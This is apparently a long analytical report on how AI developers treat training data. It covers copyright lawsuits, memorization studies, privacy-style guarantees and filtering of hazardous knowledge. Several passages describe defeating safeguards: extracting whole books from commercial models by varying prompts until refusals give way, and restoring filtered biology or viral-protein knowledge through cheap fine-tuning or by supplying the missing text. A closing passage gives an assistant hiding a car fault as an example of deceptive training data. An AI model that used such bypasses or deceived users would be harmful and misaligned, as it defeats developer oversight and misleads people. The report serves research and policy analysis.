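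One dispute is over whether unpaid licence fees count as harm. The trial judge in ROSS thought they did, and the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains that it was enough for the judge that ROSS's copying affected a potential market for AI training data. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, submitted to Stein, the law professor Sag (2026) counters that copyright owners can't control markets for transformative uses and that licensing content on the scale of the internet is impossible. Hendrix mentions another brief, in which a talent agency and a foundation argue that training licences are workable.

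Both positions have an awkward consequence. If lost licence fees always count as harm, every unlicensed use is harmful simply because it is unlicensed, but if they never count, a court has to ignore a market in which publishers already sell such licences. Evidence about how many developers could buy the licences they need would help more than either principle to settle whether lost fees should count.

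Sag also agrees with Chhabria's treatment of piracy, and thinks the way OpenAI acquired its copies bears on market harm and is not a separate use. If Stein agrees, a developer that downloads pirated books could defend the download by citing how it later used them.

The newspapers also object to a tool that looks up current articles while ChatGPT is answering. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) summarises their argument that neither the tool nor training is fair use. OpenAI says the newspapers confuse the two. The distinction matters for data treatment because such a tool can fetch an article that the developer left out of the corpus, just as it can open the tennis club's page.

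### Is the model itself a copy?

European courts have considered whether a model's weights can be an infringing copy even before anyone uses the model. GEMA, which collects royalties for German musicians, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple requests. A Munich court held that the model contained the lyrics, that this was itself a reproduction, and that OpenAI, not its users, was responsible for the outputs.

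The same court went further in July 2026, in a case about six songs and the music generator Suno. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), it found four infringements: copying for training in the United States, memorization in the model, offering the model to the public, and the outputs. The judges applied American fair use law to the training copies and still found against Suno, which had bypassed YouTube's download restrictions to collect the music. They compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which stores a picture or song imperfectly but is still a copy.

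The High Court in London had reached the opposite conclusion about Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Getty, a picture agency, dropped its claim about training because it could not show that any training took place in Britain. It argued instead that the model was an infringing copy that Stability AI had imported. The judge rejected this because the model did not store the pictures, but later allowed Getty to appeal the point.

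The Freelance describes the German and British rulings as a direct contradiction, but some of the conflict between them comes from differences in the evidence. The Munich judges had seen the models output songs, whereas the London judge found that Stable Diffusion neither stored nor reproduced Getty's works. Whether a model holds a copy may depend on the model and the work, and researchers can test that.

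### Getting whole books out

Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues tested it in a 2025 study of 14 open-weight models and 200 books. They moved through each book, gave a model a short passage and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50 tokens. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

P(passage) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

A model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.99 will produce a whole 50-token passage about 61% of the time. At 0.9 per token, it will succeed about once in 200 attempts. Reciting a long passage therefore requires a probability close to 1 for almost every token, and a model rarely assigns such probabilities to original prose it hasn't memorized.

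Most of the models had not memorized most of the books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a few almost completely, including *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Given only the first few words of the first chapter, it generated nearly all of the Harry Potter novel, more than 300 pages, with small errors.

These findings explain how both sides in a lawsuit can be right about the same family of models. The writers who sued Meta could not get more than 50 words of their own books from its models, so their case was weak on this point. The owner of the Harry Potter copyright would have had a much stronger case. An average over all books would not accurately describe either situation.

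Companies that sell access to their models can add safeguards, so Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in *Extracting books from production language models*. They asked each model to continue a book's opening, then kept asking for more. If a model refused, they tried many random variations of the request until one worked. They measured the share of the book that the model reproduced in long, nearly exact blocks.

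| Model | Did it need the varied requests? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% of the same book |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | Up to 95.8% of a book |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes, far more of them | About 4% of a book before it refused to continue |

Safeguards evidently made a difference for GPT-4.1. But the researchers used different settings for each model, so the table isn't a fair ranking, and all four models are old by the standards of late 2026. Still, the table shows that a company can't assume a model hasn't memorized a book just because it normally refuses to reproduce it.

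### Fifty tokens or five words

Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, about 37 English words, before they say they have extracted memorized text, because shorter matches are more likely to happen by chance. Suppose a good model that has never seen a novel can guess each next word one time in four. It will get five words in a row about once in 1,000 attempts, which could happen many times in a long experiment, but it will get 37 in a row only about once in 10²² attempts. Real words aren't equally predictable, so these odds are only illustrative.

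*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) counted much shorter matches. Its researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on one author's books and tested them on other books. They split each test book into excerpts of a few hundred words, had GPT-4o summarise each one, and asked the fine-tuned model to expand each summary 100 times in the author's style. They then marked every run of five or more words that matched any part of the book and added up the marked words. By this measure, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books.

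Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that this figure does not measure memorization. Cooper, who worked on both book studies above, wrote the critique in September because people preparing lawsuits had begun asking about the paper. One objection is that some of the matches are short. For 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the paper reports 20–51% coverage even though no single answer matched its own excerpt for more than 20 words in a row.

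The other objection concerns the summaries, which are about half as long as the excerpts and keep the same order of events. The researchers did not count any five-word phrase that a summary shared with the answer. But if a summary mentions Frodo, his companion Sam and a walk down to the marsh, a model can easily write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" without having memorized the book, and the method would count that sentence as memorized.

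The researchers had tested whether the summaries alone produced the high scores by fine-tuning models on invented stories instead of real novels. Coverage fell, which they took as evidence that the summaries alone did not. Cooper points out that GPT-4o still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale* after this fine-tuning, a result the researchers call "near-zero extraction". They also fine-tuned models on Haruki Murakami's novels alone and tested them on other writers' books, to show that the text could not have come from the fine-tuning. This addresses the fine-tuning data but not the summaries, which still described the book being tested. A better check would be to run the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained, since any "memorization" of those would have to be false.

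Some of the paper's evidence is still sound. Its longest single match was about 460 words, which is too long to have come from rearranging a summary. Cooper accepts that fine-tuning can bring out memorized text that a model would otherwise withhold, and expects it could reveal a great deal in commercial models. But the paper hasn't shown that the models hold 85–90% of these books, or that a reader could use a model in place of the book. The matching fragments are scattered through other text, and putting them in order requires a copy of the original. Cooper estimates that GPT-4o's answers alone would have cost about $11,500 for 81 books.

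The 50-token standard is a rule about evidence, and a court has no reason to treat it as the boundary of infringement. A few distinctive lines of a song could infringe even if they run under 50 tokens, while a much longer passage might be lawful because it comes from the King James Bible or because a critic is entitled to quote it.

### Why privacy research answers a different question

Lawyers on both sides of copyright cases have cited research on privacy leaks. Carlini (2025), in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*, warns them against doing so. Carlini helped lead much of this research, including the study that recovered 604 memorized passages from GPT-2. He thinks the only conclusion lawyers can draw from the research is that models sometimes output their training data.

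A single leak can do serious harm, so privacy researchers look for the worst case and choose the prompts most likely to produce a leak. They also stop once they have shown that leaks happen, so the GPT-2 total is a minimum. A judge deciding whether ChatGPT takes sales from a newspaper needs a figure closer to an average over ordinary use.

OpenAI has offered Stein a figure of that kind. Its expert found 24 verbatim copies in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That is roughly one in 830,000, low enough to suggest that few people use ChatGPT as a free newspaper archive. The rate is weak evidence of what the model has memorized, because hardly anyone asks a chatbot to recite an article. At that rate, a billion conversations would also contain about 1,200 copies, any of which might infringe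 someone's rights. A court may need both the average, to assess market harm, and the worst case, to assess what the model contains.

Carlini's example of a misused number comes from a study of image generators. One legal filing stressed that the researchers had generated 175 million pictures and found only 109 copies, or about one in 1.6 million. But they had generated 500 pictures from each of 350,000 captions, so the rate per caption was about one in 3,200. Carlini doesn't want lawyers to rely on that rate either, because the researchers had chosen captions whose pictures the model was likely to have memorized, and were looking for faces, not art. Getty cited the same study in its own case, though none of the 109 pictures was Getty's.

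Privacy researchers also look for different text than copyright researchers do, since a private phone number is a fact that can't be copyrighted and a famous poem is protected expression that isn't private. Most of what Carlini and colleagues later recovered from ChatGPT was boilerplate found all over the web. This was enough to warn hospitals that models repeat their training data, but it was of little use to a novelist. Tests designed for copyright can also miss privacy leaks. A phone number is only a few tokens long, so a study that counts only passages of at least 50 tokens can miss every leaked number.

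### Near access-freeness

In law, an author who happens to write the same line as someone else, without ever having seen it, hasn't infringed anything. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) turned this idea into a mathematical guarantee in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*. Take a protected work C, and let safe_C be a model trained without it. Another model p is k-near access-free if, for every such work, every prompt x and every output y,

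p(y | x) ≤ 2^k × safe_C(y | x)

Suppose the safe model would write a certain stanza by luck with probability 2⁻¹⁵⁰. If k is 10, the other model may write it with probability at most 2⁻¹⁴⁰, so in practice it never will. The rule hardly restricts a phrase such as "once upon a time", because the safe model would often produce it anyway.

One way to build such a model is to divide the corpus in two, so that each protected work is in only one half, and train a model on each. Call them q₁ and q₂. The combined model gives each output the lower of their two probabilities, scaled up so that the total is 1:

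p(y | x) = min{q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x)} / Z(x)

If q₁ has memorized the stanza and q₂ was not trained on it, the lower of their two probabilities is tiny, so the combined model is very unlikely to output the stanza. Z is the overlap between the two models' predictions. When they overlap on half of the total probability, Z is 0.5 and k is 1. The guarantee weakens as the overlap shrinks. The developer also has to run two models, each trained on half the data.

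The formula looks much like that of differential privacy, which limits how much one record can change the trained model and so protects even against someone who inspects its weights. But near access-freeness limits only the model's answers. In the example, q₁ still contains the stanza, and the Munich court might well call that an infringing copy.

Differential privacy protects long works less well than short ones. A novel of 100,000 tokens would fill about 98 records of the size Google used for its privately trained model, VaultGemma. The guarantee weakens with each record a work fills, so an ε of 2 for one record becomes about 196 for the whole novel, which is too high to give any meaningful protection. The guarantee still limits how well the model can learn a paragraph that falls within a single record and appears nowhere else.

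Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2023) object to both approaches in *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?*. Copyright exists to encourage people to use and build on earlier works, as long as they don't take protected expression without permission. Privacy methods try to hide whether a particular text was in the data, so they also hide the parts that anyone may copy. They can keep a model from learning a fact that appears in only one history book, which copyright doesn't require. They can also miss real copying, because a model can meet the mathematical privacy requirement for each page separately and still reproduce a verse that fans have quoted on hundreds of pages.

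*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that a near access-free model can still let users copy a work word for word. The limit, k, applies to each answer separately, so a user can collect the work in small pieces. For instance, a model that has never seen a novel can guess its next letter correctly about one time in 26. A k of 4.7 lets another model give the right letter every time, so a user can extract the whole book with several hundred thousand questions.

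Cohen's alternative takes the user's behaviour into account. If a user would be very unlikely to copy a novel when working with a model that never had access to it, the real model should keep that risk low too. This guarantee doesn't cover someone who pastes in half of the novel and asks for the rest. Cohen shows that differential privacy provides this protection if the developer first deduplicates the data so thoroughly that each protected work affects only one record. This answers part of the objection in *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?*, because the definition concerns copying instead of mere presence in the data. The deduplication condition is very hard to meet for a widely quoted book.

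### Which treatment addresses which wrong

| Treatment | Obtaining the copy | Training on it | Reproducing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed or public-domain corpus | Yes | Yes, within the terms | Partly; the model may still recite, and a licence may not cover that |
| Honouring opt-outs | Yes, if the crawler checks first | Yes, where the law recognises them | Only if no copies remain elsewhere |
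| Deduplication | No | No | Partly |
| Output filter | No | No | Mostly, for close copies on the developer's own servers |

Training only on licensed and public-domain text reduces copyright risk the most. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues built an 8-terabyte corpus of such text, *The Common Pile* (2025), and trained 7-billion-parameter models on up to 2 trillion tokens of it. The models performed about as well as Meta's first two Llama models of that size. This shows that a useful model doesn't need unlicensed text, but developers now train on ten times as many tokens, and nobody knows how much recent fiction or journalism they could license at a price they would pay.

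Licence labels can be wrong. Uploading another person's novel under an open licence doesn't make it free to use, but a filter that relies on the label will let it in. A permissive licence on a dataset may cover the compilation but not every page in it.

Honoring opt-outs costs less but keeps out less of the copyrighted text. OpenAI, the defendant in the New York case, says that it relied on web data subject to Common Crawl's policy of obeying robots.txt, blocked the publishers' domains and did not bypass paywalls. Judge Stein has not ruled on these claims. Even if they are all true, blocking a publisher's domain does not keep out copies of its articles that readers paste into forums or other sites republish. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) found that leaving out sites that had opted out made almost no difference to small models' general knowledge, though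 excluding major publishers did hurt their performance in biomedicine.

Deduplication only makes recitation less likely. If a corpus contains 40 pirated copies of a novel and the developer deletes 39, the last one is as unlawful as before. Deduplication also leaves in the many short quotations of a famous book, since each is in a different document. It can even worsen the developer's legal position, because software that keeps whichever copy it found first may delete a licensed copy and keep a pirated one.

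An output filter compares the model's output with an index of protected works and blocks long matches. It can reduce exact copying at little expense and without retraining, but it will miss paraphrases and thinly disguised characters. It can also block a teacher from lawfully quoting a passage. In the Munich case against Suno, a filter would not have changed two of the four findings, because copying for training and memorization in the model both happen before there is any output to check.

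Developers cannot use any of these tools to determine whether a given copy was lawful to use. For that, someone has to record each document's source, the date and the terms when the crawler or buyer obtains it.

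## Hazardous knowledge

A record of every document's source and terms of use would settle many copyright questions, but it wouldn't reduce the risk from a virology paper that its authors have put online for anyone to use. The paper contains no offensive language or private information. If it adds any danger, it does so by making a model slightly more capable.

### An ability with many sources

To help someone cause mass harm, a model would need some specialised facts, but also a lot of ordinary skill. It would have to follow technical instructions, plan a long project and work out why a laboratory procedure keeps failing. It can learn most of this from textbooks, student forums and equipment manuals, all written for harmless purposes. Because these skills are spread across many pages, deleting any one page would hardly weaken them.

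Models can also learn a subject from short passages scattered through other text. Rathi and Radford (2026) recall in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2 learned basic French even though OpenAI trained it on English web pages, a few of which quoted a sentence or two of French. A developer who deletes every textbook on a subject may therefore leave much of that subject in the corpus.

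The warning signs that work for other risky data fail for hazardous knowledge. Extraction tests look for word-for-word copying, but a model may recite a paper's abstract without being able to use it, and one that can use it will explain it in new words. Deduplication doesn't help much either, because the relevant papers differ from one another. Tone is misleading, because an angry post calling for an attack may contain no useful facts, while the papers that matter are dry and careful. A toxicity filter would delete the post and keep the papers, and a quality filter would favour the papers.

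A filter for hazardous knowledge has to sort text by subject. Researchers can't responsibly publish exam questions about real weapons work, so they test these filters using stand-ins, such as harmless questions from neighbouring subjects, all of medicine, or viral proteins. None of the published experiments directly shows how much harder a filter would make a real attack.

### Removing whole documents

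Chen and colleagues at Anthropic trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and the other on data from which a small classifier had removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They topped up the filtered set from a larger pool so that both models had the same number of documents. They then tested the models on WMDP, a public multiple-choice test with four options per question on subjects close to weapons work.

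Filtering reduced accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic describes this as a reduction of "33% relative", because a model that guesses at random gets 25% and only the part above that reflects knowledge:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

If a model can answer a share k of the questions and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. This gives k = 11.6% without filtering and 7.7% with it. Filtering cut k by a third, but k was already low. Each score has a margin of error of 0.4 points, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about a quarter to two-fifths. It is hard to tell from this whether the same filter would cut k by a third in a model that started at 80%.

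The filter did not significantly lower scores on tests of chemistry and biology, general knowledge, code or prose. Those results depend on the threshold, and when Chen and colleagues filtered more aggressively, chemistry and biology scores fell most.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect in *Deep Ignorance*, a study by the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens, then midtrained them on 50 billion, and filtered biology relevant to weapons out of the data for both stages.

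Their two-step filter used a list of key terms that a language model had drawn from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the corpus, went into the training data without further checks. A small classifier then picked out which of the rest to remove, so a page advising people to cover their coughs could stay even though it mentioned pathogens. The whole process took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

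They also tried filtering without the classifier, deleting every document the word list caught. This removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of the midtraining documents. With the classifier, filtering removed about 5% of the midtraining documents.

The unfiltered model scored about 50% on WMDP's biology questions. The filtered models fell to chance level on a version of the test that didn't list the possible answers in the prompt. They did better when the prompt included them, perhaps because models learn general tricks for multiple-choice tests. Filtering did no measurable damage to their general knowledge.

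O'Brien and colleagues then tested whether someone who downloaded the model could restore the missing knowledge. They trained the filtered models further on the same 24,453 documents, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The models improved but still performed well below the unfiltered one. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. Some failed even when the researchers trained the models on harmless Wikipedia articles. Training on those articles taught the filtered models nothing about the missing subject.

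The protection was much weaker against someone who supplied the missing text. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions, each answerable from the abstract of a particular paper, and put the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well because, although they lacked the facts, they could still use a paper they were given. Circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a model's internal activations when a forbidden topic comes up, did protect against this attack. Nothing the researchers tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

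The effect of filtering wore off much sooner in *DETER*, where the filtered model caught up after about 100,000 tokens, roughly one three-thousandth of what the models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood. The two studies used different subjects, models and tests, so neither token count can be assumed to hold elsewhere.

### Removing parts of documents

A document filter can only keep or delete whole pages. Suppose 100 web pages contain 1,000 tokens each, 50 of them about a hazardous subject. Deleting the pages removes 5,000 hazardous tokens and 95,000 harmless ones, while keeping them leaves all 5,000 hazardous tokens in the corpus.

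Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as the stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject. In one version, the model could still read the medical words as context, but the training algorithm ignored its predictions of them. In the other, they replaced the words with a placeholder, so the model never saw them.

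The hard part was deciding which tokens were medical. Nobody has a large corpus with every token labelled, and a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features that people can describe. They picked out about 600 medical features and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker activations, to catch the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not just its last word. They used these labels to train a small classifier that read the text on both sides of each token. It needed little enough compute to run on the whole corpus.

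Researchers tested models of 521 million parameters, varying the threshold so that the filter removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. When token and document filtering reduced performance on medical text equally, token filtering reduced performance on biology less.

They expressed the size of the effect as a slowdown:

slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model ÷ computing an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss on medical text

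For the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold when medical tokens were replaced with placeholders. The second figure is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because a model's loss falls slowly as computing increases, so a moderate difference in loss can produce an enormous ratio. The exam results are easier to interpret. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, slightly worse than unfiltered models on biology, and as well as unfiltered models on other subjects. One model answered a health question with the false statement that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

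Toxicity filtering can leave a model worse at recognising abuse, so a model that lacks hazardous knowledge might also be hard to control. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained without the medical tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

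Their explanation is that a model can learn to refuse whenever the words are unfamiliar. That shortcut doesn't work for toxic content, because an insult can consist of words the model has often seen in harmless sentences. The shortcut is also imprecise. The filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer who had removed both subjects from the training data would struggle to make a model discuss one and refuse the other.

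O'Brien and colleagues offer a related, speculative explanation for why bad examples sometimes help with toxicity but don't seem necessary here. A model can be rude without any particular knowledge, whereas precise scientific facts come from a small share of the documents. This explanation fits their results. The ordinary skills behind a dangerous ability come from throughout the training data, so a filter can remove only the specialised facts. If someone puts those facts back, the model can already use them.

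### Recovery for under $80

Restoring knowledge that filtering removed can take few resources. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and elsewhere, measured how much this takes in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Protein language models train on sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, instead of words. Biologists use them to predict things like how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers typically release these models with open weights and filtering as the usual safeguard. The developers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, likewise left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data.

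Protein data should be easier to filter than web data, because biological databases record which organism each protein comes from. Maiwald and colleagues trained models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Their narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, which made up 0.11% of the entries. The broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8%.

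In models with 650 million parameters, the narrow filter increased error on viral proteins by about 0.15 bits per amino acid and the broad filter by about 0.23, while performance on other proteins hardly changed. The broad filter removed 42 times as many entries, but its effect was only 1.6 times as large.

The effect of filtering also grew with model size. The researchers compared each model's ranking of mutations with rankings from laboratory experiments. As the unfiltered models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, their correlation with the laboratory rankings for viral proteins rose by 0.196. For models trained without viral proteins, it rose by 0.071, or 36% as much, but on other proteins these models gained 99% as much as the unfiltered ones.

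The results behind these averages vary widely. At the largest size, one family of viruses accounted for more than three-quarters of the increase in error, and it was the only family for which the researchers could be confident that mutation predictions got worse. It was also the family on which the unfiltered models performed best. Filtering can't remove much knowledge where a model would have learned little anyway, so a fall in the average score doesn't show that the filter weakened the model on the viruses that matter most.

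Maiwald and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the sequences they had removed until the models caught up with the unfiltered ones. For models that had lost all viral proteins, the computing needed to bring their error back down was:

| Model size | Operations needed (billion billion) | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million parameters | 0.29–0.44 | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–15 |
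| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 |

For a model with 3 billion parameters, the cost is less than the price of a textbook. This excludes the work of finding the sequences, but most of them are in public databases. The cost rises with model size, and the researchers think it could become a real obstacle for much larger models.

A filtered model regained some of its lost ability without any viral data. After the researchers trained it on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, it closed 63% of its original gap in predicting viral mutations, and 33% of the gap on a separate set of tests. A biologist with no interest in viruses could therefore partly undo the safeguard by accident. Scale AI, with Princeton and other institutions, also found that despite filtering, harmful knowledge may persist in the inner layers of such models, where common techniques can recover it.

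Nobody has worked out how to convert a better score on viral proteins into a probability of harm, and Maiwald and colleagues don't try. They show only that the safeguard fails against anyone with the sequences and modest skill.

They also estimate that the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used only about $50 of computing. They treat that as the price of recovering the knowledge, while O'Brien and colleagues count the run as an attack that the models resisted. Both teams would agree that computing isn't the main barrier. O'Brien and colleagues put more hope in the scarcity of good training text, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make and a truly dangerous collection would take rarer expertise. That hope is reasonable for knowledge scattered across thousands of papers, but much weaker for viral proteins, which biologists have already sorted and labelled.

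### How much science a filter would cost

In early 2026, Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, explained on X why the company had decided that filtering wasn't the right fit for chemical and biological weapons. He granted that filtering is attractive because, if a model doesn't know a dangerous subject, the developer needn't worry about users tricking it into helping or about thieves stealing its weights.

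But Anthropic had found that removing only text directly about such weapons had a fairly small effect on what its models could do. Broader filtering gave mixed results, and Wei expected that it would work only if it removed a very wide range of biology and chemistry. He wasn't sure the lower risk would be worth the loss to medical and other research. He also expected the problem to grow as models do more of their own research with search tools and rely less on what they have memorized. Anthropic preferred classifiers that check requests and answers, which it can update when someone finds a new way around them. Wei added that the balance could differ for other threats, including misalignment, and for subjects with little legitimate use.

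This is compatible with Anthropic's own 2025 study, though it may look like a reversal. The 33% relative reduction was also a drop of 2.9 points, which Wei could fairly call small.

Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering work for *Deep Ignorance*, welcomed the account but wanted more evidence before giving up on filtering. Wei hadn't said how much related knowledge the models lost, how sophisticated the filters were, or whether the tests resembled textbook questions or practical work. It was also unclear whether Anthropic had run all the relevant experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. O'Brien also asked what had replaced the deleted documents. In his team's experience, adding more general biology repaired most of the accidental damage. Their models scored almost at chance on the hazardous questions, with no notable loss on ordinary biology questions.

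The disagreement depends partly on whether the model is meant to help students or researchers. The ordinary biology questions in *Deep Ignorance* were roughly at college level, and a model could pass them while being useless to a virologist. The blunter filter removed about one document in twelve, so the corpus could easily have lost research that no college exam covers. O'Brien's evidence shows that a filtered model can still help a student, but it does not resolve Wei's worry about researchers. A developer would need harder tests to do that.

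O'Brien suggested that a developer could get round the problem by pretraining a model on filtered data and then making two versions of it. Most users would get the version without the hazardous knowledge, while registered scientists would get one trained further on the removed documents. Another approach confines that knowledge to a part of the model that the developer can remove. Either way, somebody has to check who the scientists are, and the version with the hazardous knowledge needs better protection against theft.

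### Open-weight and closed models

Wei was writing about a closed model, which Anthropic runs on its own servers. The company can refuse a request, monitor an account or add a new classifier overnight. Filtering is one of several safeguards, and the protection it adds to the others has to outweigh its drawbacks.

Safeguards on a hosted model can raise the threshold, C / (C + H), considerably. If a harmless virology paper adds 9 units of value to the model and removing a harmful one prevents 9 units of harm, the threshold is one half. If safeguards would stop 90% of the harm anyway, removing the harmful paper prevents only 0.9 units, and the threshold rises to 9/9.9, or about 0.91. A company with these safeguards could therefore keep a paper that a company without them might remove, even if the same classifier gave it the same score.

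Developers of open-weight models can't rely on refusal training and input filters. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* blog post points out that these are plausible protection only when people use a model through an interface that the developer monitors. O'Brien made the same distinction in his reply to Wei. A developer can reasonably debate whether to filter a closed model's training data, but a determined person can extract any knowledge an open-weight model contains.

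Filtering is therefore most needed for open-weight models, but strangers can also retrain these models. In autumn 2026, O'Brien wrote that *Deep Ignorance* may have been too optimistic about filtering and should have put more emphasis on its failure against attackers who retrain a model or give it the missing text. In 2025, he had discounted the danger of attackers supplying the text, because a person with a search engine could read the same documents without a model. That argument was more convincing when models mostly answered questions. Now that they carry out long projects themselves, a model that can act on a paper may add a lot even for someone who already has the paper. He now wants developers to invest in methods that stop a model from learning the material later or reasoning about it when it appears in a prompt.

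Filtering an open-weight model's training data can still prevent some harm, because many people who might misuse the model won't assemble a dataset and run a training job, even a cheap one. This holds even if the filter stops only casual misuse, provided the developer doesn't treat it as proof that the model is safe to release.

### Current practice

Filtering is now standard on lists of safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an industry body, includes filtering and unlearning among the ways to limit what a model can do. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026) lists filtering as one of five current practices, along with post-training, monitoring, access controls, and testing before release.

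Recent system cards reveal little about how companies filter hazardous knowledge out of training data. Neither OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra nor Anthropic's for Claude Fable 5 names weapons knowledge as a filtering target, although OpenAI reported a biosecurity-focused filter for its open-weight gpt-oss models.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI gave unusually specific results in October 2026, for hacking instead of biology. It had removed hacking-related material from the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro and kept general coding. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that the cuts covered both the training text and the simulated tasks on which the model practised. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

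| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the earlier model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3. Attacking software takes much the same skills as writing and debugging it, so preserving general coding ability also preserves most of the hacking ability. There are also fewer specialised facts for a filter to remove than in biology.

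The timing may also have limited the effect. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the new model is a version of K3 with much more post-training. Cuts at that stage can't remove what K3 already learned in pretraining.

Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By its own scores it succeeded, since DeepSeek's open model did better. But the goal is modest, because it limits only how much one release adds to the tools already available and would let each developer match the most dangerous open model so far.

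### The five assumptions

A single filter suits hazardous knowledge less well than it suits toxic content. A classifier can usually recognise a document's subject, so the harm is partly visible on the page. But it can't measure how much the document adds to an ability that the model is also learning from other text. Rathi and Radford point out that some text strengthens an ability without containing any of the relevant knowledge.

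Less exposure does mean less knowledge, as long as nobody alters the model or gives it the missing text. In the experiments with medical text and proteins, filtering became more effective as models grew, at least up to 3 billion parameters. Nobody has published a comparable experiment on models near the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has roughly a thousand times as many parameters as the largest model in those experiments.

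Using the same filtering threshold for every data risk would be the most harmful mistake, because a threshold strict enough to catch every trace of abuse would also remove research that doctors and biologists need. Hosted and open-weight models may need different thresholds even for the same papers.

Removing hazardous knowledge from a model works only while the developer controls both the weights and the material that reaches the model. A company that runs the model on its own servers must secure the weights, screen any service that lets customers train the model further, and monitor what the model's search tools return. The developer of an open-weight model controls none of this after release.

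The remaining assumption, that the harm comes through the model and not from collecting the data, holds for a single published paper but can fail for a collection. Storing a virology paper on one more server does no extra damage. But a good filter also produces a collection of everything it removed, sorted by subject, which is close to the training set that O'Brien and colleagues hoped an attacker would find too expensive to build. Maiwald and colleagues kept theirs private. Unlike a developer that filters out insults, one that filters for hazardous knowledge has to delete the removed documents or guard them as carefully as the model's weights.

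## Text that may teach a model to deceive

A model trained on stories in which machines lie to their makers might behave like those machines. The stories don't need to be kept from human readers, who can't do any harm with them.

### Three kinds of text

The web has a lot of writing about deceptive AI, such as film plots, news reports on chatbots that misled people, and research papers on how a model might trick its developers. All of it describes AI from the outside, and most of it reaches a model in pretraining.

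An example answer can show the assistant itself deceiving a user. A user might ask whether a used car is safe, and the assistant might hide a fault it has noticed. Developers train models to imitate example answers, so a deceptive one teaches deception directly.

Most writing about lying has nothing to do with AI. A bank's page on phone scams, a history of double agents and a detective novel all show how people deceive each other. A model needs this knowledge to recognise fraud or follow a novel's plot.

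A model can know all of this and still be honest, just as a fraud investigator can. The risk depends on whether the model lies when lying would help it reach a goal, not on what it knows or can recite.

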